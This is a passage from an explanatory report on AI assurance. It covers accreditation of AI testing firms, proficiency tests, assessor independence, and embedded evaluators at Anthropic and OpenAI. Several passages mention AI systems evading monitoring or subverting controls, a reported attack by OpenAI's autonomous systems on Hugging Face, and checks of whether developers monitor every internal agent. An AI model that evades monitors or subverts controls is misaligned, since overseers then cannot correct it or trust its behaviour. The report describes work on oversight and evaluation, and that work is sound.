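*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that much of the useful information in a worn-out test comes from the few tasks that are still hard and haven't leaked. The body could keep only these, but if 20 of 100 tasks are left, the margin of error grows to about 22 points either way. Adding new hard tasks would usually be better.

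### Can formal standards keep up?

A test written at the start of the three-year formal process may be obsolete by the time the standard comes out. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko reports the concern that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. If that is true even of methods that specialists can revise at will, a committee that relies on national votes seems unlikely to keep up.

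The usual proposal is to change the tasks but keep the method and the process for changing them the same. In driving tests, for example, examiners vary the route, but learners know which manoeuvres to practise. A formal standard could specify how to write, check, rotate and retire tasks without containing the tasks themselves.

This is a good answer for tests such as the one on bank fees. The fees change every year, but comparing the agent's answers with the fee schedule will remain a sensible method. It is less convincing for dangerous capabilities, where the methods have changed too. Since 2023 AISI has moved from questioning models in a chat to setting them self-contained hacking puzzles, and then to having them attack whole networks. A standard that allowed only puzzles would have become inadequate even if the puzzles were updated, because puzzles can't show whether a model can chain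 dozens of steps together across a network.

For fast-moving risks, the formal standard should contain only the parts that change most slowly: how to define the property, what to report, how to number versions, how much notice to give and who may approve each change. A government institute or an industry group could keep the test method in a separate document and revise it there within months. Developers would know how and when the test could change, but they would have to follow the separate document to know what the test currently involves.

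Dividing the documents this way gives more power to whoever maintains the method, and changes to the method often go through a less open procedure. Such changes can also move the threshold in practice. If the rule requires safeguards for any model that can take over "a company network", replacing The Last Ones with Zero Energy would exempt models that can defeat only weak defences. The side-by-side results would show this before the change took effect. If the same models fall on each side of the threshold in both versions, the technical body can reasonably make the change by itself. Otherwise, whoever has the authority to set the threshold should decide.

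## Accrediting assurance providers

A well-maintained test helps the bank only if a competent firm runs it. Even if two firms follow the same version of a protocol, one may set up the agent wrongly or mark its replies carelessly. An accreditation body can look for such faults by examining each firm before approving it and periodically afterwards.

### From application to withdrawal

A testing firm that wants accreditation to measure how often AI customer-service agents leak private data has to agree on a scope with the accreditation body. "AI testing" would be far too broad. A useful scope might be "measuring how often text-based agents reveal account data to English-speaking callers who impersonate customers". A bank whose agent also reads emails could then see that it needs a further test. The firm would submit its written procedure and earlier reports on this kind of work with its application.

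The scope also has to allow for changes in the test. If it names version 2.3, the firm is no longer covered when version 2.4 comes out. Accreditation bodies in other fields sometimes grant a flexible scope, which lets a laboratory adopt a revised method once it has checked that the method works and recorded those checks. AI testing will probably need this more than most fields, although it means relying more on the firm's judgement.

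CVs and course certificates are weak evidence that staff can do the work. The accreditation body could instead ask the firm's engineers to find a leak planted in an agent, and its graders to mark 200 transcripts that experts have already marked. It should test the people who will handle ordinary jobs, since the firm may have one excellent researcher who writes the procedures and a dozen new graduates who carry them out.

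The accreditation body needs the firm's ownership records, contracts and client list to check its impartiality. A firm that sells privacy filters shouldn't test agents that use them, and a firm that earns 60% of its revenue from one developer may hesitate to fail that developer's products. Accreditation can't remove all of this pressure, because much of it comes from who selects and pays the assessor for each job.

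The review of methods should check whether the procedure gives consistent and correct results. For AI, the evidence would include repeated runs on an agent that hasn't changed, a comparison of the automatic grader's scores with those of human experts, and logs that let someone else recalculate the score. The firm should also show how it protects secret test tasks and clients' unreleased models.

Next, assessors from the accreditation body watch the firm carry out a real assessment, with the client's permission. Much of an AI test is software running unattended, so the assessors would learn more from watching staff set up the agent, argue over an ambiguous transcript and tell the client about a bad result than from watching the test run. Firms take more care when someone is watching, so the assessors should also regrade a few past assessments chosen at random.

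People who did not carry out the assessment then decide whether to accredit the firm, and they may require it to correct faults first. If they accredit it, the body publishes the exact scope of the accreditation so that the bank can compare that scope with the test it wants to buy.

Surveillance checks whether the firm still deserves its accreditation. ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for accreditation bodies, allows an accreditation cycle of up to five years, with assessments at least every two years. Two-year gaps are long for work such as testing AI systems' hacking ability, where a procedure that worked at one visit could be useless by the next. Some events should prompt an early visit, such as the departure of the only engineer who understands the firm's testing software. Renewal at the end of the cycle involves a fuller reassessment, which should cover new methods as well as old ones.

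The accreditation body may suspend a firm while the firm fixes a serious fault, such as a leak of test tasks. It may withdraw accreditation if the firm can't fix the fault or has falsified results. The firm should also correct any earlier reports the fault affected. For example, if a faulty grader affected 14 reports, the firm should tell all 14 clients and repeat the grading.

### Accredited certifiers of AI management

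Much of the accreditation now available for AI covers firms that certify organisations' AI management systems against ISO/IEC 42001. ISO/IEC 42006, *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), applies to these certifiers and adds to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. National accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in the UK and the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) in the US, decide whether to accredit each certifier.

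In September 2025, seven certifiers were close to UKAS accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 and another 12 were applying. UKAS had set up a technical advisory committee to define good practice, and was witnessing assessments in the UK, the US, China and India. BSI, the UK's national standards body, was the first certifier that UKAS accredited for the standard, according to ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* (2025). The Dutch accreditation body, RvA, has also accredited BSI.

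When it published ISO/IEC 42006 in the UK, BSI (2025) warned of a "wild west" of unchecked providers, saying that hundreds of British firms offered AI assurance and that many of them also developed AI. BSI sells certification, so it benefits from wariness of unaccredited rivals, but the standard does address the conflict of interest BSI describes. A certifier may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. Nor may it carry out their internal audits, even under another name such as "inspection". It may teach public courses that give only general information, and during an audit it may point out weaknesses but not recommend specific solutions.

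The standard is also specific about people. Each auditor needs:

- at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year related to AI
- at least 24 hours of training that includes auditing AI management systems
- at least ten days of auditing, or three audits of management systems, within the last five years

The whole team must understand AI, but its members can divide the specialist knowledge needed for a particular client. One might know about image recognition and another about hospitals. The team leader should normally have taken part in three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Few people had done so when the standard came out, so until the end of 2027 three audits of information security management are accepted instead. A certifier can therefore meet the standard today with a team leader who has little experience of auditing AI management.

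One year of AI experience may be enough to judge whether the software company has a sensible procedure for testing its agent, but it would rarely be enough to design a difficult test, which isn't the certifier's job. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't certify any model's test results, however many bodies back it. ISO/IEC 42006 requires the certificate to state that it does not authorise labelling products, processes or services. A product certification scheme can reuse the management audit to avoid duplicating work, but it would need evidence about the product from another source.

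### Schellman and the secret algorithms

Accounting Today's *Schellman takes the lead as an AI watchdog* describes how the audit firm Schellman became the first certifier that ANAB accredited for ISO/IEC 42001. Accreditation took about eight months in 2024, before ISO/IEC 42006 existed. ANAB watched Schellman audit Evisort, which makes contract-management software, and gave feedback through several rounds of changes. It then watched an audit of StackAware, which helps companies manage AI risk, and visited Schellman's office to examine its policies.

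The process was new to ANAB as well. According to Schellman's chief executive, Avani Desai, companies initially had to make their algorithms transparent. Desai objected that few would agree to this because algorithms are often trade secrets. ANAB eventually accepted the argument, but that left open how auditors could deal with bias and hallucination without seeing proprietary information.

This account comes from Schellman, which had a commercial interest in the outcome. By the time of the article, it had signed 26 contracts with clients who wanted the certificate. Still, the concession is reasonable for an audit of management. An auditor can read a company's bias tests, complaints and records of repairs without seeing its source code. These documents show whether the company looks for problems and acts on them, but they don't prove that its test results were correct.

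ISO/IEC 42006 now leaves the certifier to decide whether it has enough access to do an adequate audit. Before the audit, the client must say which confidential information, such as source code or raw data, it won't make available. If the certifier can't do an adequate audit without that information, the audit has to wait until the two sides agree on access. This is sensible, but it relies on certifiers being willing to turn away paying clients. During surveillance, an accreditation body could ask how often a certifier has insisted on more access, and look closely at one that never has.

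Technical testers can measure many kinds of bias from a system's answers alone, but some tests require access to the model itself. A secure computing environment can let them examine a system without exposing the developer's secrets. The UK government notes that AISI, Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined have piloted such an environment for AI evaluation.

### Singapore's accredited testers

In Singapore, the AI Verify Foundation, a subsidiary of the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), runs a scheme to accredit firms that test AI systems. EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) reported in May that the scheme would start by the third quarter. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) named the first five accredited firms on 14 October: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. The public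 launch came two weeks after the third quarter ended, but the foundation probably began accepting applications during that quarter, because assessing five firms takes time.

The AI Verify Foundation checks each testing service that a firm claims to offer against technical guidelines, according to its *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* page. It also checks the firm's track record, finances, capacity and commitment to doing business in Singapore. Accreditation is free and lasts 12 months, after which the firm must apply for renewal and meet any new requirements. Yearly renewal suits a field where methods change quickly, and charging no fee keeps the foundation from depending on applicants for income. However, the foundation wants to increase the supply of testing firms and may introduce them to customers, which could make it reluctant to reject too many applicants.

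IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, said the foundation recognises firms for particular testing skills and that accreditation doesn't mean a firm can test every type of AI system. The foundation says an accredited firm's assessment doesn't cover later updates to a system or risks that arise when the buyer connects it to other software. Both exclusions matter for the bank, which will connect the agent to its account records.

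The bank should also check whether a firm's scope includes agents. The guideline the foundation gives as an example covers applications built on language models, such as chatbots. Chee (2026), in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*, reported that IMDA released its kit for agents on the same day it announced the five firms. The foundation may therefore not have assessed the firms against that kit, unless it used a draft.

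### Why the UK started with people

The UK considered accrediting assurance firms a year earlier and decided that the market wasn't ready. The UK government's September 2025 roadmap weighed three ways to improve the quality of AI assurance:

| Model | Who or what gets approval | Benefits | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionalisation | Individuals, through certification or registration | Firms can show that their staff are qualified; newcomers get a clearer route into the work | Needs a system of training and qualifications; hard to say where the profession begins and ends |
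| Process certification | A procedure, such as a bias audit | More consistent services; easier access to foreign markets | Slow and costly; a poor fit for tailored services; may imply agreement that doesn't exist |
| Accreditation | The assurance firm | A mark of credibility; buyers can find approved firms more easily | Few standards to use; services too varied for general requirements |

The roadmap concluded that professionalisation had the greatest potential in the near term. Its main objection to the other two models was that both need technical standards, and those for AI were still new, few or in development. As a warning about process certification, it cited a 2021 survey on the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products. Approval took six months to a year on average, and many firms stayed out because of the cost.

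A profession can begin with a code of conduct and a list of skills before anyone agrees on exact test methods. Even so, the government thought it might be premature to set up a regulated professional body. It planned to start with a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, and suggested certifying AI auditing first because that specialism was relatively mature.

The government convened the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium for this work in June 2026. BCS, a professional body, leads the consortium, and its *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* lists UKAS, BSI, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) and the Ada Lovelace Institute among the members. In its first year the consortium is to produce the code of ethics, a registration process, the skills framework and a description of the information that assessors need. It will also make recommendations on data standards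 and the future of the profession. It has not yet decided whether practitioners should earn a certificate through training and examinations or join a register that checks their existing skills. In *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), techUK still expected professional certification to begin with auditing.

The government has also funded measurement. Its procurement website, Find a Tender, records a £10.5 million contract for NPL to run a Centre for AI Measurement from April 2026 to March 2030. *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement* (Horton, 2026) describes the centre as a central part of the AI Assurance Innovation Fund, for which the roadmap had promised £11 million. If the contract comes out of that sum, only £0.5 million remains for anyone else. The roadmap said the fund would open for applications in spring 2026, but in September techUK's *One year on* (2026)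 was still discussing what the fund should support "as it opens for applications".

According to the same page, the sector still had no agreed skills framework or professional body. By 30 November, *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* (Buckley, 2026) described the roadmap's delivery as well under way, but still urged the government to support flexible certification for practitioners. Singapore accredited firms five months after announcing its scheme. Approving five firms for particular tests is a much smaller task than creating a profession, so this speed doesn't make Singapore's approach better. But it does suggest that the UK could have accredited some technical testers while it worked on the rest.

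### A proficiency test for AI laboratories

Laboratories in other fields also take proficiency tests, in which an organiser sends them all the same sample and compares their results. A laboratory that tests AI would receive a frozen model, a copy that nobody changes during the exercise. If the laboratories tested a developer's live service instead, the effects of an update halfway through could be mistaken for a disagreement between them.

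Suppose several accredited laboratories run the same 200 security tasks on a frozen model under the same settings. The agreed value is 60%, and the organiser has set a standard deviation of 3 points for judging the results. A laboratory's z-score is *z* = (*x* − *X*)/*σ*, where *x* is its result, *X* is the agreed value and *σ* is the standard deviation. If it reports 68%, then *z* = (68 − 60)/3 = 2.67. By convention, a score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, one at least 3 away from zero is unsatisfactory, and anything in between is questionable:

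| Laboratory | Reported score | *z* | Conventional reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61% | 0.33 | Satisfactory |
| B | 55% | −1.67 | Satisfactory |
| C | 68% | 2.67 | Questionable |
| D | 50% | −3.33 | Unsatisfactory |

A questionable result is a reason to investigate but not enough to justify withdrawing accreditation, because competent laboratories sometimes get one by chance. If results vary normally around the agreed value with this standard deviation, about 5% will be more than two standard deviations from it. Among 20 competent laboratories, the chance that at least one gets such a result is about 60%.

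Laboratory C counted 136 successes, 16 more than the agreed value implies. Suppose its transcripts show that its automatic grader accepted 12 answers that experts would reject. The corrected score would be 62%, with a z-score of 0.67. The laboratory would then need to repair the grader and check any client reports that relied on it.

The organiser should set the standard deviation in advance, based on how precise the results need to be. If the organiser calculated it from the laboratories' own results, a few careless participants could raise it to 6 points. Laboratory C's z-score would then fall to 1.33, and nobody would look at its grader.

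Proficiency tests are harder to interpret for AI than for chemistry. A water sample contains a fixed amount of lead, but a model's score depends partly on elicitation, meaning how well the tester draws out the model's abilities. If all laboratories use identical settings, the exercise shows only whether they can run and grade a test. To compare their skill at elicitation, the organiser could add a round in which each laboratory chooses its own prompts and tools within a fixed budget. The highest score might then reflect the best work, provided the transcripts show no cheating.

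Using the participants' average as the agreed value in that round would be a mistake, because if most laboratories elicited the model poorly, the most skilled one would look like the outlier. The organiser could instead train a model to have a known weakness, such as revealing account balances to any caller who claims to work in the fraud department, and see which laboratories find it. The organiser could sometimes send the model through an ordinary client, so that laboratories don't know they are taking a proficiency test.

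The published criteria for Singapore's scheme don't include proficiency tests, but the scheme's annual renewals would be a convenient time to hold them. In the UK, NPL could be a good organiser, since its new centre aims to base AI assurance on measurement science. Through their joint exercises, government AI institutes have gained some practice in having several teams test the same system.

### Is accreditation premature?

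An accreditation body needs to know what good work looks like, but experts don't agree on this for many AI tests. In April 2026 Singapore was still proposing an international standard for benchmarking and red-teaming generative AI, as Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* describes. Singapore accredited its first testers six months later. A buyer who sees "accredited" may assume the methods are more settled than they are. Accreditation could also slow improvement if firms keep using an approved but outdated method to avoid another review.

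Small research groups may be unable to afford accreditation. If accreditation costs £40,000 a year in fees and staff time, that adds £400 to each job for a firm that does 100 assessments a year, but £10,000 for a research group that does four. Other requirements can exclude small groups even when there is no fee. ISO/IEC 42006 requires certifiers to have insurance or similar cover in proportion to their clients' revenue. A similar rule for testers could prevent a six-person group from assessing a large developer. Singapore's scheme is for companies that sell testing services and can show sustainable finances, so a university team that invented a test might not qualify to offer it.

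Narrow scopes solve part of this problem. A body can accredit firms for tests whose methods are well understood without implying anything about other tests. Applicants also have less to prove, though a narrow scheme can still be hard to enter. *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms* (Tarre, 2026) describes a new accreditation from CREST, a nonprofit cybersecurity body, for firms that test the security of AI systems. Applicants must also hold or apply for CREST's accreditation in penetration testing, which means breaking into computer systems with the owner's permission. This requirement makes sense because CREST wants firms to test the whole system, including its data sources and connected tools. But a group that studies only how to manipulate language models would have to qualify in a second field.

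Certifying individuals is easier on small groups, because one qualified researcher could keep the certificate when moving from a university to a start-up. Many such certificates already exist. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) mentions one, the Certified Artificial Intelligence Practitioner, which is accredited under ISO/IEC 17024, the standard for bodies that certify people. It emphasises practical skills across industries, so on its own it is little evidence that someone can audit a bank's AI agent.

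Assurance work is too varied for a single certificate. The roadmap's research found that governance auditors need more leadership and strategic skills, while technical assessors need deeper knowledge of complex AI systems. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology interviewed 15 professionals and experts, who broadly agreed that assurance requires technical, legal and risk-management expertise but disagreed about who should certify it. The two organisations recommended separate tracks that people could combine.

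Professional standards can also come from older fields. *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025), from ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, says that assessors can apply ISAE 3000, an existing international assurance standard, to AI. It leaves open whether that standard is sufficient.

However, certifying a person does not check their employer's software, record-keeping or conflicts of interest. A certified engineer could find a serious leak, and a manager could then remove it from the report. Buyers therefore need some check on the firm as well.

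Accreditation seems justified now for tests such as running a published benchmark under fixed settings or measuring leaks of account data, because assessors can tell good work from bad. It is premature for a new test of whether an agent can evade monitoring, because an accreditation body could check little beyond the paperwork. Governments and buyers should let unaccredited groups do that work and ask them to disclose their methods in detail. For more settled tests, a small group could work under an accredited firm that checks its records and takes responsibility for the report. ISO/IEC 42006 forbids certifiers to outsource ISO/IEC 42001 audits this way, though they may use individual outside experts. A scheme for technical testers could allow such outsourcing.

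## Appointing an assessor who can report freely

Accreditation shows that a firm can measure privacy leaks, but the software company can still pick the most lenient accredited firm, give it three days with an old version of the agent, and withhold the report if the result is bad. An assessor's freedom to report depends on who selects it, who pays it, what access it gets, who sets the scope and who controls publication.

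In September 2026 the heads of several of the largest AI developers publicly backed embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access much like an employee's. Days later, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Several signatories run evaluation organisations and would gain from wider access, but the letter is specific enough to check contracts against.

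### Who selects and who pays

Letting the developer choose the assessor is the quickest arrangement, because the developer knows which firms understand its technology and can check that they will keep its secrets. But it could also hire several firms and publish only the most favourable report. If an agent is borderline and each of four accredited firms has an even chance of passing it, a developer that hires one firm gets a pass half the time. A developer that hires all four has about a 94% chance of at least one pass, assuming the firms judge independently. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement that stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. Registering engagements in advance would expose the unpublished reports, as it does with unpublished tests.

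The bank could choose the assessor, because it will suffer if the report is wrong. That makes sense for one large contract, but 50 banks buying the same agent would pay for 50 tests. A neutral body could assign one assessor for all of them. It would need to know which firms are competent and which have conflicts of interest, and the developer would have to open its systems to a firm it hadn't picked.

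Payment can influence an assessor even if nobody offers a bribe. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recall that the auditor Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron and ignored signs of fraud. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors and promises, in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), that no payment depends on the results. But the assessor's next contract still might depend on them. If a developer renews a $500,000 contract 90% of the time after a mild report and 50% after a harsh one, a harsh report costs the assessor $200,000 in expected income.

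Some assessors refuse payment and depend on donors instead, but Koivula and Tlaie consider philanthropic money too unpredictable and scarce to support the whole field. Refusing payment also doesn't remove personal ties. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that its shared research centre hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026) quotes this disclosure in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself under the rules for accountants.

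Anthropic has taken a different route with the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Anthropic will pay Accenture, though it acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses deploy AI. The open letter would rule out evaluators that do other significant business with the developer, so the two companies should disclose how much other business they do with each other.

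### Access and scope

Testing only the finished model misses many risks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a model can do harm inside the company long before its release, and that much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. Apollo's example is an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development, so Apollo argues that testing the final version could not have caught it.

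Deeper access takes engineers' time and makes leaks more likely. The open letter still asks for access equivalent to that of highly privileged employees, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff. It makes an exception for customers' data.

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) distinguishes access from evidence in its title. Assessors' work becomes evidence if they test a definite claim, could have found it false, and publish enough for readers to follow the reasoning. The presence of six assessors with company laptops does not prove anything by itself. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, likewise said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

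Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes one way to turn access into evidence: the developer states its safety claims, and the evaluators try to verify or falsify them. Suppose a developer claims that it monitors every AI agent its staff use. An assessor could use computing bills to list the agents, compare the list with the monitoring logs, and start an unregistered agent to see whether anyone notices. If 3 of 40 agents are missing from the logs, the claim is false.

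However, a developer that writes the claims may leave out its weakest areas. An assessor that sets the whole scope can examine those areas, but the developer then can't plan its engineers' time or prepare secure access. Agreeing on a core scope in advance and letting the assessor pursue other problems it finds would suit both. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to adjust the scope as problems emerge, and to define their own metrics instead of validating the company's.

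*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026 by the research organisation GovAI, recommends that the core of an assessment cover three subjects: how the developer monitors its internal agents, what security controls and permissions it places on them, and whether its models are aligned, meaning that they pursue the goals the developer intended. It also recommends continuous assessment, with detailed reports at least every quarter.

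The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly built assessment system could overlook the most consequential mechanisms of risk, or neglect the harms that most affect people. GovAI's core addresses the first danger better than the second. An assessor who spends four months looking for sabotage by AI models won't find out whether the bank's agent misleads customers who speak little English. Somebody else has to check that, which is a good reason for developers to admit several organisations with different expertise, as the letter requests.

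### Who controls publication

In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside assessors. The contracts required assessors to submit any publication for written approval, and treated both the outputs of unreleased models and the contract terms as confidential. An assessor with an unwelcome finding about an unreleased model would therefore have needed OpenAI's permission to publish it, or to describe the terms that restricted publication. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and it approved several, including METR's report on GPT-5.

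A developer can protect its secrets with less control than this. It can have a right to correct factual errors, which does little harm if the assessor decides what counts as an error. It can also have a right to delay a report. A 60-day delay would let the developer fix a hole in its safeguards before attackers read about it, but if the developer can keep extending the delay, the report may come out after the model is obsolete. Finally, it can have a right to redact particular details. The open letter accepts redactions only for a limited time, and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety.

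Developers have a strong case for keeping some control over what assessors publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing and training. Protecting trade secrets can also serve safety, since a report explaining how one company sped up its research would help less careful companies do the same. And a company that can't redact anything will probably show its assessors less, so the public may learn more if some redaction is allowed.

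This argument supports withholding evidence but not conclusions. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a summarised or redacted report and giving the full one to boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators. They note that companies already share sensitive information under controlled terms with financial auditors, potential buyers and penetration testers.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

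Readers also need to know how much an assessor had to take on trust. Brundage and colleagues proposed a scale for this in January 2026. They define frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims, and evaluation of the developers' systems and practices against relevant standards. "Frontier" covers general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. Auditors must have deep and secure access to non-public information, so testing only the released product would not count.

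Their audits cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI. The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how confident a reader can be in the findings:

| Level | What the auditors can assess | What they must take on trust | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system | Much of the information the company supplies | The best current practice; recommended baseline for frontier AI |
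| AAL-2 | More non-public information, and risks across the company | Fewer of the company's statements | Recommended near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Less again, but they can't rule out serious deception | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough to rule out materially significant deception by the company | Very little | Not yet feasible |

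To check the earlier claim that a developer monitors all its internal agents, auditors at AAL-1 might test the monitor on agents that the company shows them. At AAL-2, they might read the logs themselves and interview the engineers. To rule out deception, they would have to establish that the logs are complete and that no unlisted computers are running agents, which is very hard when the company controls the records.

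AAL-1, the recommended baseline, is more demanding than it sounds, because every frontier developer would have to match the best current practice. It is still a weak guarantee, since a company that wanted to mislead its auditors could probably do so at AAL-1 and perhaps at AAL-2. A certificate that mentions only "independent audit" would hide this. Printing the level on the report would warn readers. Because findings go out of date as systems change, the paper also recommends that each one state the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically when they no longer hold.

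### METR inside Anthropic

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had started giving employee-like access to a six-person team from METR, which uses company equipment and workspace. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*), but it can require redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

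A report the following month showed how much a right to redact can remove. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not be surprising.

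For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. The report discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. It could also reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on the redacted information, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

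The missing evidence matters because the range is wide. At 1.3 times the old rate, a year's worth of progress takes about nine months, and at 3 times it takes four months. Outsiders can't check which is more likely, so they have to trust METR's judgement. That is better than trusting Anthropic's, but it makes METR's independence and competence more important. A second assessor, under the same duty of confidentiality, could read the full version and say publicly whether the conclusions follow from it.

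Some evidence suggests that METR is willing to criticise Anthropic. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of its Claude Opus 4.6 model, or a less capable one, causing a catastrophe by automating research. In May, METR (2026) published a review concluding that the report did not adequately support this claim. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence, partly because of its sample size and framing, and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests. Publishing such a review takes some independence, but METR would need more if it thought a model too dangerous and Anthropic wanted to go ahead.

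### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that they will examine whether models try to subvert the controls on them, whether training encourages this, and whether anyone could detect it from the models' reasoning. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks from early December reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests.

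Goodfire, by contrast, will analyse the inner workings of models mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make models safer, but a firm that helps a developer improve its training shouldn't later give the public an independent opinion on the result.

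Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives its terms in unusual detail. Compared with the open letter's conditions and METR's autumn work at Anthropic, they look like this:

| Decision | AI Evaluator Forum's conditions | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Several independent organisations | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI chose Transluce and must approve each staff member |
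| Payment | Nothing that depends on findings; no other significant business | None; free tokens | None; free computing, devices and workspace |
| Access | Equivalent to highly privileged employees | Internal data and about 15 interviews | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| Scope | Systems, serious incidents and company practices | How far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research | OpenAI's alignment tests |
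| Publication | Redactions limited in time and purpose | Anthropic could redact anything non-public; METR could disclose this | OpenAI can request redactions; no published results on internal-only models |

OpenAI may screen Transluce's staff for security risks, confidentiality risks and conflicts of interest. Those are sensible grounds, but a company could also use them to keep out a known critic. That would be harder if the company had to give the assessor written reasons for each rejection and the assessor could publish the number of rejections.

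The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a more serious limit. Transluce will have access to at least one such model, but its public report will cover only released ones. If Apollo is right that some of the worst risks arise before release, the public report will leave those risks out. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also take disputes directly to that committee. The committee can act on the findings, but the public will have no way to tell whether it has.

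Apollo also can't publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week in October. OpenAI can reasonably want to check this before Apollo publishes it, because the engineer could be wrong. But if OpenAI declines to attest and Apollo can't get the logs, readers will learn only that OpenAI declined and how this limits Apollo's conclusions.

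OpenAI also approves in advance which employees Apollo may talk to. If anyone else gets in touch, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee who wants to report a problem discreetly is unlikely to do so if the company has to be involved. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help assessors find their blind spots, and criticised the lack of access to the company's internal messages.

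These terms fall short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Transluce and OpenAI plan to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027.

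The new terms clearly improve on the 2025 contracts. Transluce has editorial control, apart from the restrictions on publication, and will report which requests for access OpenAI declined. Apollo can explain how redactions affected its conclusions, and OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But OpenAI can ask assessors to delay publication, and the value of the other rights will depend partly on how long those delays last.

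Anthropic and OpenAI admitted these assessors voluntarily. Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, whereas banks can't revoke the authority of their supervisors, to whom Anthropic's chief executive compared embedded evaluators. A contract could make it awkward to dismiss an assessor by setting a fixed term and requiring the company to publish its reasons, but the developer would still decide whom to invite next time.

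### A federal clearinghouse

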